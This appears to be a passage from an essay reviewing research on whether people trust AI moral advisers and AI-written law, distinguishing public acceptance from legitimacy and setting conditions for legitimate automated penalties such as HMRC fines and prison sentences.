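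In another 2025 study, by Simon Myers and Jim Everett, people trusted moral advisers less when told they were AIs. Even people who agreed with an AI's advice expected to disagree with it more in future than with a human adviser. Avery similarly reports evidence that people see law as having less authority when they know a machine wrote it.

All of this research measures opinions, which may be a poor guide to what people do. Avery also cites a 2025 study in which people tended to defer to AI in morally complex decisions and felt less responsible as a result. An official might say in a survey that machines should not judge people and still approve nearly everything a machine recommends.

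### Preference and legitimacy

What people accept and what they ought to accept are separate questions. If most people in a town preferred judges of their own religion, other judges' rulings would still be legitimate. Likewise, people may like a chatbot's moral advice even if it has no right to fine them.

Avery sometimes treats these questions as one. He defines legitimacy by whether people see legal authorities as fair and therefore trust and obey them. Surveys are good evidence about legitimacy in that sense. But he also asks whether AI-made law would be law "in the full and proper sense", and we can't settle that with a survey.

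Preferences still matter to a government because people may be less willing to obey decisions they consider unfair, and voters can choose to reserve some decisions for humans, as they do with juries. Their reasons for preferring a human also matter. Evidence of an AI system's accuracy could reasonably change the minds of people who think human judges are more accurate, but it would be irrelevant to people who want a judge who belongs to their community.

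A legitimate penalty requires at least a law that authorises it, a chance for the person to put her case, reasons she can challenge, and someone with the power to correct mistakes. HMRC could meet these conditions when a computer issues a £100 penalty, even if the computer feels nothing, provided that the appeal is more than a formality.

A prison sentence for tax fraud must meet the same conditions, but it also condemns the offender on behalf of the community. There is a reasonable case for leaving condemnation to people who can feel indignation and who live under the same law. That case would be just as strong if most of the public came to trust AI judges.
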